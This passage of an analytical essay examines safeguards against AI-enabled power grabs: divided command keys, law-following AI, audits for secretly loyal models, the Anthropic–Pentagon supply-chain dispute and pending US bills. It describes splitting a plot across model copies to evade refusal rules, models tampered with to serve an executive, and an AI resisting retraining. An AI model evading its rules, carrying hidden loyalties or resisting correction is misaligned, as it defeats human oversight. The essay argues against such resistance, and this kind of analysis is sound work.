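In the middle row, rival projects hardly reduce the risk, because five projects also have five leaders who might try to seize power. More projects make people safer from autocracy only if the others can reliably stop the one that goes wrong. The 10% may also be too low for a central project, since a head of government would probably command it, and in nonplus's forecast heads of government are a greater danger than company leaders.

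Separate companies can also depend on the same suppliers. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips in early 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A government with power over those few firms could restrain five AI projects almost as easily as one, whether its reasons were good or bad.

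Another option is to keep one project but divide command. Suppose five people hold keys to the system, and each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive order and a 10% chance of blocking a proper one. If all five must agree, an abusive order gets through about one time in 100,000, but somebody blocks 41% of the proper ones. If any three are enough, each mistake happens less than 1% of the time. This works only if the five judge independently, which they won't if the president appoints them all.

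The rule for stopping the system could be different. A research project could let any keyholder switch it off, because a needless stop would waste only a few days' work, but that would be too dangerous for an army in battle.

### Could the AI refuse?

An AI system that refuses illegal orders is the nearest substitute for a soldier who does. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents in government to follow the law even when their operators tell them to break it. Such an agent could stop an abuse at once, while a court might take months.

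An AI meant to refuse illegal orders would also have to decide what the law is. Suppose a president orders AI agents to freeze an opposition party's bank accounts, and attaches a memo from his own lawyers saying that an emergency law allows it. If the agents accept such memos, they won't restrain a president who can have one written. If they refuse whenever the law is in doubt, they will refuse many lawful orders too. They could wait for a judge, which would do little harm with bank accounts but might be disastrous if a missile were on its way.

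Some developers have written rules that go beyond the law. Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access Claude models, forbids Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, says nobody should use the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode people's participation in civic life. These rules are public, so outsiders can test whether the models follow them.

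A plotter could try to evade the rules by dividing the work among copies of a model. One copy might write payroll software for a new security unit while another compares radios, and neither task would look illegitimate on its own. A developer may also build special models for governments, and Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models.

The developer can also retrain the model. When Claude's aims conflict, the constitution generally puts safety first, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic chose this priority because current models may have flawed values that people need to correct. Claude may therefore refuse to help with a coup, but it shouldn't fight being retrained, and the retrained version might not refuse. An AI that did resist retraining could stop a corrupt chief executive from removing the rule against helping with a coup, but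 it would also preserve any mistake its developers had made. Dividing the authority to retrain, as with the five keyholders, seems better than letting the AI decide whether it can be retrained.

### Who checks the developers?

To detect whether a company's leader has made its AI secretly loyal to himself, Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. The data and code may show signs of tampering even if the model behaves well in tests. But the leader may control these records, so Forethought wants security that holds against senior executives as well as outsiders. This could mean logs that no executive can delete and a rule that several people must approve any change to the training.

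Outside assessors have recently started working inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access much like an employee's. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

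In an early case, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may have been a good reason, but the redactions left the public less able to judge the company's lead over its rivals, which is one of the things people would need to know to see a dangerous concentration of power coming. Both companies let the assessors in voluntarily, so a chief executive with something to hide could send them away, though that would itself be a warning.

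Sharing access to the best AI would make it harder for one group to outwit everyone else. A parliamentary committee with the same system as the president could search his budget for hidden drone contracts. Giving everyone that system would also help criminals, so a developer might limit it to courts, legislatures and other institutions it could monitor. But an institution that rents its AI can lose it overnight, as Anthropic's customers did when the US restricted the Fable model in June.

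Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers. If three companies each provide 3,000 robots and one company's robots turn out to be secretly loyal to its chief executive, the army still has 6,000 others. Forethought adds that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Without that limit, buying from several suppliers does little to restrain a head of state who commands all the robots. It even helps him by making a supplier that objects easier to replace.

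### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government had a chance to do that in February 2026. The most detailed account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

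In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had written existing surveillance law without AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

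On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later noted that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security instead of as a threat to it.

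Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to *When the Guardrails Come Off* (Ryan, 2026), OpenAI says it also opposes mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the public has no independent way to check whether its terms work in a classified system. Anthropic pointed out in its lawsuit that the Pentagon had attacked Iran with help from the tools it was banning.

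Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. His evidence was mainly a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts.

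| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law in question | A procurement law from 2010 | A supply-chain security law from 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

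The wording of the laws explains part of the difference, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model already in use, and Lin found no evidence that the company would sabotage a future one. Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon didn't need to show bad intentions. The appeals court said the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon couldn't be expected to use an old one for ever.

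The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority in Washington, pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without losing any Pentagon business. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he wrote that the government acted only when the talks failed. Lin gave more weight to the government's statements, including Hegseth's complaint about the company's "arrogance".

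Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether the ruling could apply to a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

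Both decisions stand for now. The government can't enforce Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

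The dispute hasn't ended all cooperation. Since April, Anthropic has worked with several agencies on using its Mythos model to defend computer systems. But Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Should a supplier limit the state?

The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If the army came to depend on one company's AI, and the company could decide which lawful operations to support, its chief executive would hold a public power that nobody had given him. Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Lin's decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates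 when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Dividing power over AI could also delay urgent military decisions. Michael says Anthropic told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing an attack could hardly wait for the company to respond.

Anthropic argues that it knows its own product's faults, and that "lawful" is a poor guide where the law has gaps. For example, a promise to use AI lawfully wouldn't rule out the mass recording of public conversations that Amodei described in January. An AI trained only to follow the law would have satisfied Hegseth. Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

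The Pentagon has said that it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have barely restricted what the Pentagon did, and the dispute was mostly about who had the right to set them.

The state's right to choose another supplier is hard to dispute, and Lin accepted it. But Anthropic estimated that penalties reaching its other customers could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and the government offered no evidence against this. A company might give up one contract to keep a rule against helping with repression, but few would risk their whole business. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

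The contract was a weak safeguard, because Anthropic couldn't have known if the Pentagon had broken it, and the Pentagon arranged to replace the company within months. But Anthropic's refusal forced the government to state its demand in public, where judges, voters and Congress could argue about it. Congress could settle the matter better than either side by deciding which kinds of surveillance and which autonomous weapons the law allows.

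### What the rules cover in December 2026

Congress has not done this. The main federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

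Good auditors might discover that a chief executive had tampered with a model. But the commitments Reuters describes apply to companies and don't restrict what a government may do with the AI it buys.

Three major proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Trahan's sets no binding federal safety standards.

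The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. The evaluators could make a model's secret loyalty harder to hide. The liability rule wouldn't help against an AI-enabled coup, because the AI would be doing what its operator intends.

All three proposals would give new powers to a department whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. An honest administration could use these powers to stop a reckless company, but a dishonest one might delay approval for a developer that refused its demands, or use its evaluators to learn which models would obey it. The bills therefore do more to prevent abuse by companies than abuse by governments. Congress could reduce this problem by having the evaluators report to both parties in the legislature and giving the regulator's leaders fixed terms.

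State laws don't fill the gap, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose their safety practices, and disclosure helps only if the institutions that receive the information can act on it. Ryan proposes independent review bodies with security clearance, which could check whether safeguards in classified systems work as described in the contracts. Forethought suggests rules aimed directly at governments, such as a ban on using government AI for partisan purposes.

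### Who could enforce a rule against a president?

A president who breaks the rules faces fewer checks than a chief executive, who has to worry about regulators, auditors, rival companies and his own staff. The president commands the regulators and can replace many of the officials who might object, so the main remaining checks are the courts, Congress and the suppliers.

The Anthropic case shows how courts still restrain a president. Some agencies cut off Claude within hours of Trump's order, but a preliminary ruling the next month stopped them from carrying it out, and Anthropic's federal contracts survived while Lin considered the case. The ruling worked only because officials obeyed it. If AI agents ran those agencies and their developers had trained them to put the president first, a ruling might change nothing. A law-following AI would need training to obey a court even when its operator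 told it not to, and someone other than the president would have to test whether it did.

Suppliers could build their limits into the software. Forethought expects technically enforced terms of service to outlast most safeguards, because a leader can't remove them on his own. But software that could refuse a military order is roughly what the Pentagon feared Anthropic would supply. Under the Washington ruling, such software could count as a supply-chain risk whatever the company's motives. Unless the full court or Congress changes that, a president could exclude any supplier that built in such a limit without his approval.

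Congress controls the money, so it could refuse to pay for government AI that lacked an independent test of this kind. A president could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of both houses. But presidents also have a reason to sign it, because they know a rival may inherit whatever powers they create. Forethought similarly argues that leaders in general have good reason to support strong protections while they don't know who will end up commanding the most powerful AI. That reason will weaken if one of them gets clearly ahead.
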